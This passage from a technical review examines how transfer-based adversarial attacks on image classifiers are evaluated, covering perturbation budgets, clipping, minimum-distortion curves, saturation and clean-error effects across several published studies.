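The best source also changed with the limit. I-FGSM examples made on the two VGGs together transferred best at small limits, but those made on VGG19 alone did better at large ones. Petrov and Hospedales suggest that the attack on the pair converged too quickly to change the image enough to fool the Inception family.

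### Clipping afterwards and optimising within the budget

For FGSM, clipping a strong perturbation is the same as using a smaller budget. A pixel that moved by +100 moves by +10 after clipping to 10, as it would have with ε = 10. The FGSM row is therefore equivalent to an ordinary sweep over budgets, apart from the rounding.

For I-FGSM, clipping once at the end and clipping after every step can give opposite results. Suppose a pixel's gradient is positive for 70 steps and then negative for 30, and each step has size 1. Without clipping along the way, the pixel ends at +40, and the final clip to 10 puts it at +10. If the attack clips after every step, the pixel is still at +10 at step 70, and the last 30 steps take it to −10. Clipping after every step gives the last steps more influence, so the result can differ from the overall direction of the run, which a single clip at the end preserves.

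The example keeps the gradient signs the same, but in a real attack they would differ. An unclipped attack computes most of its gradients at images far outside the final budget. The clipped image may not be the best one within that budget, and it may not even fool the source model anymore.

Clipping afterwards also changes how much of the budget the attack uses. The next table gives the approximate root-mean-square change after 100 steps, assuming, as in the earlier ResNet-50 calculation, that a pixel's gradient points in its main direction at a random 70% of steps.

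| L∞ limit | FGSM | I-FGSM, steps of 1, clipped at the end | I-FGSM rerun with α = ε/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 30 | 29 | 12 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 21 |
| 70 | 70 | 41 | 29 |

At limits of 10 and 30, the clipped I-FGSM perturbation is about as large as FGSM's. I-FGSM therefore no longer has the unused budget that held it back under α = ε/T, and it matched or beat FGSM. Above 50, the limit exceeds the amount by which I-FGSM changed most pixels, so raising it has little effect. This could explain why the I-FGSM curve flattens at 88% to 89% while FGSM catches up. An I-FGSM attack designed for a budget of 70 might still do better.

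In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Virtual Step and Auxiliary Gradients* (2022), Zhang, Kuang and colleagues took 20 steps, each larger than ε/T, and deliberately clipped the perturbation to a budget of 16 only after the last step. They also used gradients for several randomly chosen wrong labels. For adversarial examples transferred from Inception v3 to Xception, the two changes together raised I-FGSM's success rate from 13.8% to 41.6%.

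They tested the step size separately in a version of the attack that smooths the gradient. Without the extra labels, success on other networks rose as the step grew from about 0.3 to 2.6 pixel values, and gradually levelled off. Larger steps also raised transfer in the ResNet-50 experiment, where the attack stayed within the budget throughout, so this result does not show that clipping only at the end is better than clipping at every step. A direct test would compare the two kinds of clipping at the same step size and step count.

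Petrov and Hospedales may also have used a larger effective step on the Inception sources than on the VGGs. They list one step size for both families and describe running the attacks after preprocessing, which differs between the two. VGG networks take pixels on their original scale with an average colour subtracted, while Inception networks take pixels rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If they did not rescale the step, a step of 1 on an Inception network covered half the brightness range. They found that VGGs were stronger sources than Inception networks under all three attacks, as Su and colleagues had found for VGGs in general, but a mismatch in step size could have widened the gap for I-FGSM.

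### Perceived likeness instead of the largest change

Petrov and Hospedales also plotted their results against the structural similarity index (SSIM), because the L∞ norm doesn't measure how many pixels change. SSIM compares patterns of brightness and contrast in two images and equals 1 (or 100 on some scales) when the images are identical. For each attack and limit, they averaged the SSIM between the clipped images and the originals.

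Plotting success rates against SSIM instead of the L∞ limit moves the points horizontally but leaves the success rates unchanged. Two attacks clipped to the same limit can have different SSIM values, so the order of their curves can change even though the attacks are the same. In this experiment, the SSIM plots were consistent with the L∞ plots but showed larger differences between sources. Petrov and Hospedales attribute the agreement to their attacks changing pixels over similar ranges, and they expect more disagreement for attacks that alter a single pixel or a small region. They also note that SSIM is a weak measure for rotated or rescaled images.

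### The smallest distortion along one direction

Attacks such as Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool measure how large a perturbation must be to fool the source model, but for transfer the useful quantity is the size needed to fool the target.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) moved each MNIST digit along a gradient direction from a source network, in steps of 0.05, until the label changed. The source's label changed at an average L2 distance of 1.64, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The gap between the source's decision boundary and the target's averaged 0.32, or 0.63 for an adversarially trained target. An average distance of about 2.3 was therefore enough even for the adversarially trained target. The usual attack in this experiment moved the digit by 5, and a success rate measured at that distance would not show that less than half of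 it was enough on average.

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, built a measure of transfer on the same idea. They argue that the success rate at a fixed perturbation budget depends on both how good the source's direction is and how far the attack moves along it. For instance, fooling a robust source model takes a large perturbation, which will also fool most weaker targets whether or not its direction suits them.

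Their method first attacks the source model and keeps only the direction u of the perturbation, scaled to an L2 norm of √N. It then finds

d = min{ δ : the target's label for x + δu is wrong }

Because of the scaling, d is the root-mean-square change in pixel values. The success rate at distortion D is the fraction of images whose distance d is at most D, so one distance per image is enough to plot the whole curve of success rate against distortion.

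*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends the same sorting for direct attacks that look for the smallest perturbation. A fixed-budget attack needs either a separate run for each point on the curve or a search for the smallest successful ε for each image, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes.

### Five images and two attacks

An invented example shows how the order of two attacks can change. Each attack supplies one direction per image, and the numbers are the smallest distortions that fool the target:

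| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 18 | 3 | 23 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Attack B | 9 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Sorted, A's distances are 2, 3, 4, 18 and 23, and B's are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The success rates follow by counting:

| Distortion allowed | 5 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Attack B | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

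Attack A is far better at a perturbation size of 5, the two attacks tie at 8, and B is better at 10 and 16. A needs very little distortion on three images and a great deal on the other two, while B needs a moderate amount on all five. A single summary number doesn't settle which attack is better either, because B has the lower mean distortion and A has the lower median.

Maho and colleagues found a similar pattern in real attacks. DeepFool and BP, both low-distortion attacks, beat the random-resizing attack DI on images that needed little distortion, but DI did much better on images that needed more.

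Rankings of defended models under direct attack also depend on the perturbation budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Frontiers* that all ten ImageNet models they compared moved at least two places when the L∞ budget varied. They propose ranking models by the area between each model's curve and the best result at each budget. This avoids choosing a single ε, but two models whose curves cross can still receive similar scores.

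### Between a direct attack and 2,000 queries

Maho and colleagues compare each transferred direction with two other attacks on the same target. The white-box reference uses the target's own gradients and keeps the best of four attacks for each image. The black-box reference has no source model. It sends the target up to 2,000 altered images, sees only the resulting labels, and keeps the best of three methods. The score is

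(mean black-box distance − mean transfer distance) / (mean black-box distance − mean white-box distance)

A score of 1 means the transferred directions are as efficient as a direct attack, 0 means they are no better than the query attack, and a negative score means they are worse than the query attack. The paper presents the score as a ratio of areas between success curves, which equal differences between mean distances.

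The white-box reference attack fooled CoatLite-small, a vision transformer, on half of the images with a distortion of 0.19, while the black-box reference attack needed 9.7. A transfer attack from a randomly chosen source model had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the black-box attack.

The full study used 48 networks and 100 images that all of them classified correctly. The three transfer attacks were DI, TAIG, which averages gradients over several versions of an image, and DWP, which randomly removes some of the source's weights. For single sources and groups of three, the scores were:

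| Source | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| One, chosen by success rate on other networks | −0.21 | −0.24 | −1.14 |
| One, chosen by FiT | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| One, the best for each image | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Three, at random | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Three, chosen by FiT | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The researchers' method, FiT, chooses a source network for each image. It gives priority to networks whose outputs resemble the target's on 200 unaltered images and whose attack directions fool the attacker's other networks with small perturbations. Choosing a single source by its success rate did no better than choosing at random. This supports their argument that a high success rate can come from large perturbations rather than useful directions.

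The negative averages do not mean that transfer usually fails at small budgets. In the five-image example, if the mean distances were 1 for the white-box attack and 9 for the black-box attack, Attack A would score −0.125 and Attack B +0.125, although A fools three of the images at less than half the black-box mean. A few very large distances can have this effect in real data too. For one photograph attacked with DI, the distance was 5.6 with the best source, 35.9 with a random one and 87.8 with the worst. A distortion of 87.8 is far above any customary budget, yet it adds as much to the mean as ten images that need about 9 each.

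Directions from I-FGSM and PGD scored 0.29 even with the best source, while DI scored 0.52. All directions have the same L2 norm before the search, so I-FGSM's unused budget cannot explain this gap, and DI's directions must work better on the targets. Maho and colleagues did not test FGSM or vary the number of steps. Measuring d for directions from 1, 10 and 50 steps would show whether extra steps improve or worsen the direction, regardless of how they change the perturbation's size.

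Maho and colleagues varied the ε used to generate the attack direction and found that success at a given distortion hardly changed for any of the three transfer attacks. A larger perturbation budget therefore seems to help these attacks mainly by moving the image farther in much the same direction.

### The cost of the search

An attacker cannot calculate d without the target model. Maho and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies it and note that a line search with a few queries gives a good estimate. If the attacker knows that d lies between 0 and 32, five queries are enough to locate it to within 1 by halving the interval each time. The results are therefore more favourable than those of a single blind attempt, in which the attacker chooses a distance in advance and sends one image. The attack still needs far fewer queries than the black-box reference, so a score slightly below 0 can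 be a good result for an attacker who must avoid attention.

The sorted curve can also overstate how often a blind attempt would succeed at the same distortion. It counts an image as fooled at every distance beyond d, but the target may classify the image correctly again farther out, as ResNet-152 did in Liu and colleagues' test. A blind attempt at distortion D could therefore fail even if D is larger than d. Halving the interval could also miss the smallest distance that fools the target and return a larger one.

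Saving an image with whole-number pixel values can erase a very small perturbation, which is why Petrov and Hospedales rounded their images. If every pixel value changed by 0.19, rounding would restore the original. A root-mean-square change of 0.19 survives rounding only if it is concentrated, for example as a change of one level in about 3.6% of the values. This matters little for the transfer scores, because the black-box distance is about 50 times as large, but it matters to anyone who has to send the altered image as an ordinary file.

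## One attack at many budgets: steep, saturated and flat curves

Clipping or rescaling a finished perturbation tests how well one solution works at different sizes. An attacker who knows the budget in advance would optimise for it from the start, so several studies rerun the whole attack at each value of ε.

### Defended networks change places

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots accuracy against ε for 16 networks, most of them defended. Dong, Fu and colleagues searched for the smallest ε at which the attack fooled the network on each image. As with the minimum-distortion curves, they counted the image as fooled at every larger budget, so accuracy can never rise with ε. Their transferred I-FGSM examples used ten steps of 0.15ε at every budget. Because the step count was constant, these curves show the effect of ε alone, unlike the 2016 and 2017 sweeps, in which the iterative attacks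 took more steps as ε grew.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers made most of the transferred examples on an adversarially trained network called TRADES. The table gives results for three of the eight targets. PGD-AT is a network trained on PGD examples, and ADP is an ensemble of three networks trained to be diverse. The median is the budget at which the target misclassifies half of the 10,000 test images, converted here to the 0 to 255 scale.

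| Target | FGSM: accuracy at 8 | FGSM: median budget | I-FGSM: accuracy at 8 | I-FGSM: median budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, undefended | 72.9% | 17.1 | 70.3% | 12.5 |
| ADP | 73.4% | 16.8 | 71.4% | 12.2 |
| PGD-AT | 71.3% | 17.1 | 70.2% | 14.0 |

Under I-FGSM, ADP looks the most robust of the three at ε = 8 and PGD-AT the least, but by the median budget the order is reversed. The curves for ADP and PGD-AT must cross somewhere between 8 and about 12. ADP's lead at 8 is 1.2 points, a little under two standard errors, so the two may be equally robust there, but PGD-AT is clearly better at larger budgets. One likely reason for the crossing is that PGD-AT's curve starts lower, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and then falls more slowly.

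Two attacks can also perform almost equally at one budget but have different median budgets. At ε = 8, ResNet-56's accuracy was 72.9% under FGSM and 73.3% under an attack combining momentum with random resizing. The median budget was 17.1 for FGSM and 13.3 for the other attack.

On CIFAR-10, the iterative I-FGSM transferred better than the single-step FGSM to all eight targets, both at ε = 8 and by the median, and adding momentum brought no further improvement. Momentum did help on ImageNet. Dong, Fu and colleagues suggest this is because I-FGSM overfits more easily on larger images. But their ImageNet source was a normally trained ResNet-152, while their CIFAR-10 sources were adversarially trained, so image size may not be the cause.

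Under direct attack, TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT at a perturbation budget of about 13 and less accurate at about 38. One earlier study found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and another found no advantage. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) attribute this disagreement to the studies' different budgets. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that 12 of 22 robustness papers at three then-recent machine learning conferences included results for only one perturbation threshold.

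### Which curves have to rise

Every perturbation allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16, so the error caused by the worst possible perturbation for a target cannot fall as the budget grows. A transfer attack follows the source model's gradients and does not find that perturbation, so its target error could fall. But averaged over many images, the target error nearly always rises with ε, partly because larger changes also do more general damage to the image.

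A larger budget can lower FGSM's success on its source model, as it did on Inception networks in 2016 and 2017. It can also lower the conditional transfer rate, even while the target's error rises, because it may add images that fool the source but not the target.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023), Yu, Gu and colleagues used the conditional rate to test 12 attacks on 18 networks. Most attacks transferred better as ε grew, but the ranking of the attacks changed with the budget. The interaction penalty attack of Wang, Ren and colleagues transferred better to convolutional networks at ε = 16 than at ε = 32.

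The main text gives rates only for ε = 16, but they bound how much of the fall could come from the denominator, the number of images that fool the source. The penalised attack fooled ResNet-50, the source, on 92.8% of images, while the other attacks all exceeded 99%. Its conditional rate on Inception v3 was 34.4%, so about 31.9% of all images fooled both networks. If every image had fooled ResNet-50 at ε = 32 but no more had fooled Inception v3, the conditional rate would have fallen to 31.9%. The same calculation for DenseNet-121 gives a fall from 77.2% to 71.7%. A larger fall would mean that fewer images fooled both networks at ε = 32 than at ε = 16.

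A penalty with a fixed weight may restrain this attack too strongly at ε = 32, because the interaction between pixels grows, to second order, with the square of the perturbation's size. If so, retuning the weight would restore the usual rise in transfer with the budget. Yu and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and the second-order approximation is doubtful for perturbations this large.

### A better attack or a larger budget

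Liu and Wang (2025) noticed in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* that a perturbation often stops working if it shifts by a few pixels while the image stays in place. Their method, LI-Boost, averages each gradient over 30 copies of the perturbation, each shifted at random by up to 6 pixels. They ran MI-FGSM with and without LI-Boost on ResNet-50 at budgets from 4/255 to 14/255.

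LI-Boost raised the average success rate at every budget, and the gain grew with ε. At 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, adding LI-Boost to MI-FGSM raised the average success rate more than increasing the budget by 2/255 did. Liu and Wang do not report the same for 4/255 and 6/255, so LI-Boost probably helped less than a 2/255 increase there.

If S₀(ε) is the old attack's success rate and S₁(ε) the new one's, the gain in budget g is the solution of

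S₁(ε) = S₀(ε + g)

On a graph, g is the horizontal distance between the two curves, and the difference in success rates is the vertical distance. The horizontal distance matters in practice because an attacker who switches to the better method can reach the same success rate with a less visible change to the image.

The better method, LI-Boost, instead needs more computation, with 30 times as many gradients per step. Liu and Wang matched this computation by giving MI-FGSM 300 steps instead of ten at ε = 16/255, but its success rate on Inception v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%.

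The averages in the budget sweep cover nine undefended networks, including the source, ResNet-50. At 16/255, for which individual rates are available, including the source has little effect on LI-Boost's gain. The average rose from 35.6% to 47.8% with ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 41.6% without it.

### Saturation at 16/255

A constant gain in budget can produce very different gains in success rate. In an invented example, the smallest budget that fools the target is normally distributed across images, with a standard deviation of 3. The mean is 6 for attack A and 9 for attack B, so B always needs 3 more units of budget than A to reach the same success rate.

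| Budget ε | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 9% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Attack B | 1% | 5% | 37% | 99% |
| Difference, in points | 8 | 20 | 38 | 1 |

At a budget of 8, attack A looks twice as good as attack B. At 16 they look the same, because both succeed on nearly every image. A curve is saturated where its success rate is this close to the maximum. Success rates near zero also hide differences between attacks, because neither rate can fall much further.

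Liu and Wang's results show saturation for examples made on four convolutional networks together at ε = 16/255. The MUMODIG attack averages gradients along paths between images, while SIA, BSR and SID transform or rearrange parts of the image. Visformer and Swin are undefended vision transformers, and DiffPure is a defence that uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove perturbations before classification.

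| Attack | Visformer | Swin | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUMODIG | 97.1% | 96.3% | 52.8% |
| SIA | 97.9% | 97.3% | 46.1% |
| BSR | 97.6% | 96.0% | 48.4% |
| SID | 99.1% | 98.8% | 74.5% |
| SID with LI-Boost | 99.3% | 99.0% | 89.1% |

The five attacks' success rates differ by at most 2.2 points on Visformer but by up to 43 points on DiffPure. LI-Boost adds nearly 15 points to SID's success rate on DiffPure but seems to help very little on the undefended networks, where SID already succeeds about 99% of the time.

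Differences between attacks reappear on harder targets, but changing the target also changes what the test measures. SIA does slightly better than MUMODIG on Visformer but worse on DiffPure, perhaps because its perturbations survive purification less well. To learn which attack is better against Visformer, researchers would need to keep Visformer as the target and reduce the budget.

Whether 16/255 is too large depends on the attack and the target. With ResNet-50 as the only source, MI-FGSM fooled Visformer on 23.1% of images at that budget, so a better attack could still fool it on many more.

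### The move to 8/255 and 4/255

Some benchmarks have adopted smaller budgets, at first mainly to keep the changes hard to see. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) chose 8/255 in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* to make the perturbations almost imperceptible. They ran each attack for 100 steps of 1/255 on images that all the target networks classified correctly when clean.

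I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 left the target models with an average accuracy of 87.8%, so about 12% of the attacks succeeded. The strongest combination of optimiser and image transformations left them with an accuracy of 42.4%, averaged over ten source models. The two figures cover different source models, but they suggest that a budget of 8/255 can distinguish weak attacks from strong ones, because success rates are not close to 0% or 100%.

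Li and colleagues also passed the altered images through each target's usual resizing and cropping. Accuracy under I-FGSM was 87.8% with this step and 86.2% without it, so tests that omit it overstate transfer slightly. Perturbations that barely succeed are presumably the most likely to fail after resizing, so the step would matter more at small budgets, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, went down to 4/255 for their main untargeted test, to avoid overestimating transfer. They argue that at 16/255 an attack may succeed by damaging the image in general, without finding a weakness that the networks share. They attacked ResNet-50 at both budgets and tested the images on a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt, and two vision transformers. All 500 photographs were ones that every network classified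 correctly when clean. The average success rates on the three targets were:

| Attack | 16/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% |

OPS, which transforms the input image, leads by a wide margin at both budgets. BFA drops from second place to fourth, but this is weak evidence of a real change in order. BFA, AWT and MEF are within 2 points of one another at both budgets, and with 500 photographs, differences that small could be due to chance.

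The finding that the gaps between attacks narrow at smaller budgets is more reliable. BFA succeeded three times as often as FAP at 16/255, but only about 1.2 times as often at 4/255. Against the vision transformer ViT-B at 4/255, P2FA succeeded on 6 photographs (1.2%), PGD on 7 (1.4%) and BFA on 10 (2.0%). These counts are too small to rank the three attacks on that model at that budget.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that the attacks still usually fooled ResNet-50 at 4/255, so failed optimisation did not cause the fall in transfer. General damage could explain the high rates at 16/255, but a larger budget also lets an attack move further in a direction that several networks share, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

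Adding noise made without gradients would test the effect of general damage more directly. The ResNet-152 tested in 2016 misclassified 9% of images with noise of a similar size. If the newer networks behave like it, general damage could account for PGD's 6.2% at 16/255, but for only a small part of OPS's 71.9%.

Another of their results is evidence against general damage as the main explanation. PGD examples made on an adversarially trained Swin transformer at 16/255 fooled the four undefended networks 78.5% of the time, while examples made on the undefended ResNet-50 with the same attack and budget fooled the other three only 6.2% of the time. The perturbations may differ in L2 norm, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from their direction. The choice of source model can therefore matter as much as the choice of attack, and reducing the budget does not remove the source model's effect.

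Some targets are easy to fool even at 4/255. At that budget, Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked a system that purifies images before classifying them, and their examples fooled systems with other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. Showing clear differences between attacks on those targets might take a larger budget if the attacks are much weaker, or a smaller one if they are stronger.

### A flat curve from 2/255 to 32/255

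Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report that the budget had almost no effect on transfer. They ran seven attacks on four collections of medical images at budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255. The success rate between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% at the smallest budget to 79.0% at the largest. Between vision transformers, it ranged from 91.4% to 92.8%. They conclude that perturbation size does not reliably predict whether an attack will succeed.

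The attacks used the larger budgets, so early stopping does not explain the flat curve. Curl and colleagues report that the perturbations grew 16-fold in size while measures of image quality fell.

The way they counted success is a more likely cause. Their success rate is the target model's error rate, which includes errors it also makes on unperturbed images, and they do not report the number of those errors.

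The networks probably made a great many errors, because their weights were trained on ImageNet and the researchers tested them "without fine-tuning" on the medical images. ImageNet's labels are everyday objects and animals, so a network trained only on them has not learned to tell types of tissue or skin lesions apart. If the researchers gave each network a new output layer for the medical labels, that layer was untrained. A network that guesses among nine equally common labels is wrong 89% of the time.

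The effect of clean errors on the curve is easy to calculate. Let c be the error rate on clean images and E(ε) the error rate under attack. If every image that was wrong before the attack stays wrong, the success rate among the other images is

s(ε) = (E(ε) − c) / (1 − c)

For the convolutional networks, three possible values of c give very different results:

| Assumed clean error c | Success at 2/255 | Success at 32/255 |
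|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.5% | 79.0% |
| 50% | 51% | 58% |
| 75% | 2% | 16% |

If the clean error were 75%, the larger budget would make the attack eight times as successful, and the published curve would look just as flat. The real clean error may be different and surely varies between datasets, but without knowing it we cannot conclude from the curve that perturbation size is unimportant.

Other results in the paper also suggest that most of the errors predated the attack. The six attacks that used a single source model, from FGSM to an elaborate version of MI-FGSM, all had average transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. By contrast, in the ImageNet test by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, different attacks ranged from 6% to 72% at one budget. On the chest X-rays, the vision transformers misclassified 100% of the images, even when the attack came from another network and the budget was only 2/255.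 The simplest explanation is that they already misclassified all of those images before the attack. Curl and colleagues attribute the difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks on this dataset to each X-ray having several labels.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.03 between success and the L2 norm across all 3,500 combinations of dataset, network, attack and budget. This adds little to the evidence from the flat curves, because average transfer rates ranged from 52.8% to 100% depending on the dataset and type of network, and such large differences could hide an effect of the budget.

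*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the curve to budgets large enough for the attack to succeed on every image. If a direct attack's curve stays flat well below 100% success, the attack probably has a fault. For transfer, the point at ε = 0 matters just as much. It shows the clean error and requires only one pass over the unaltered images.
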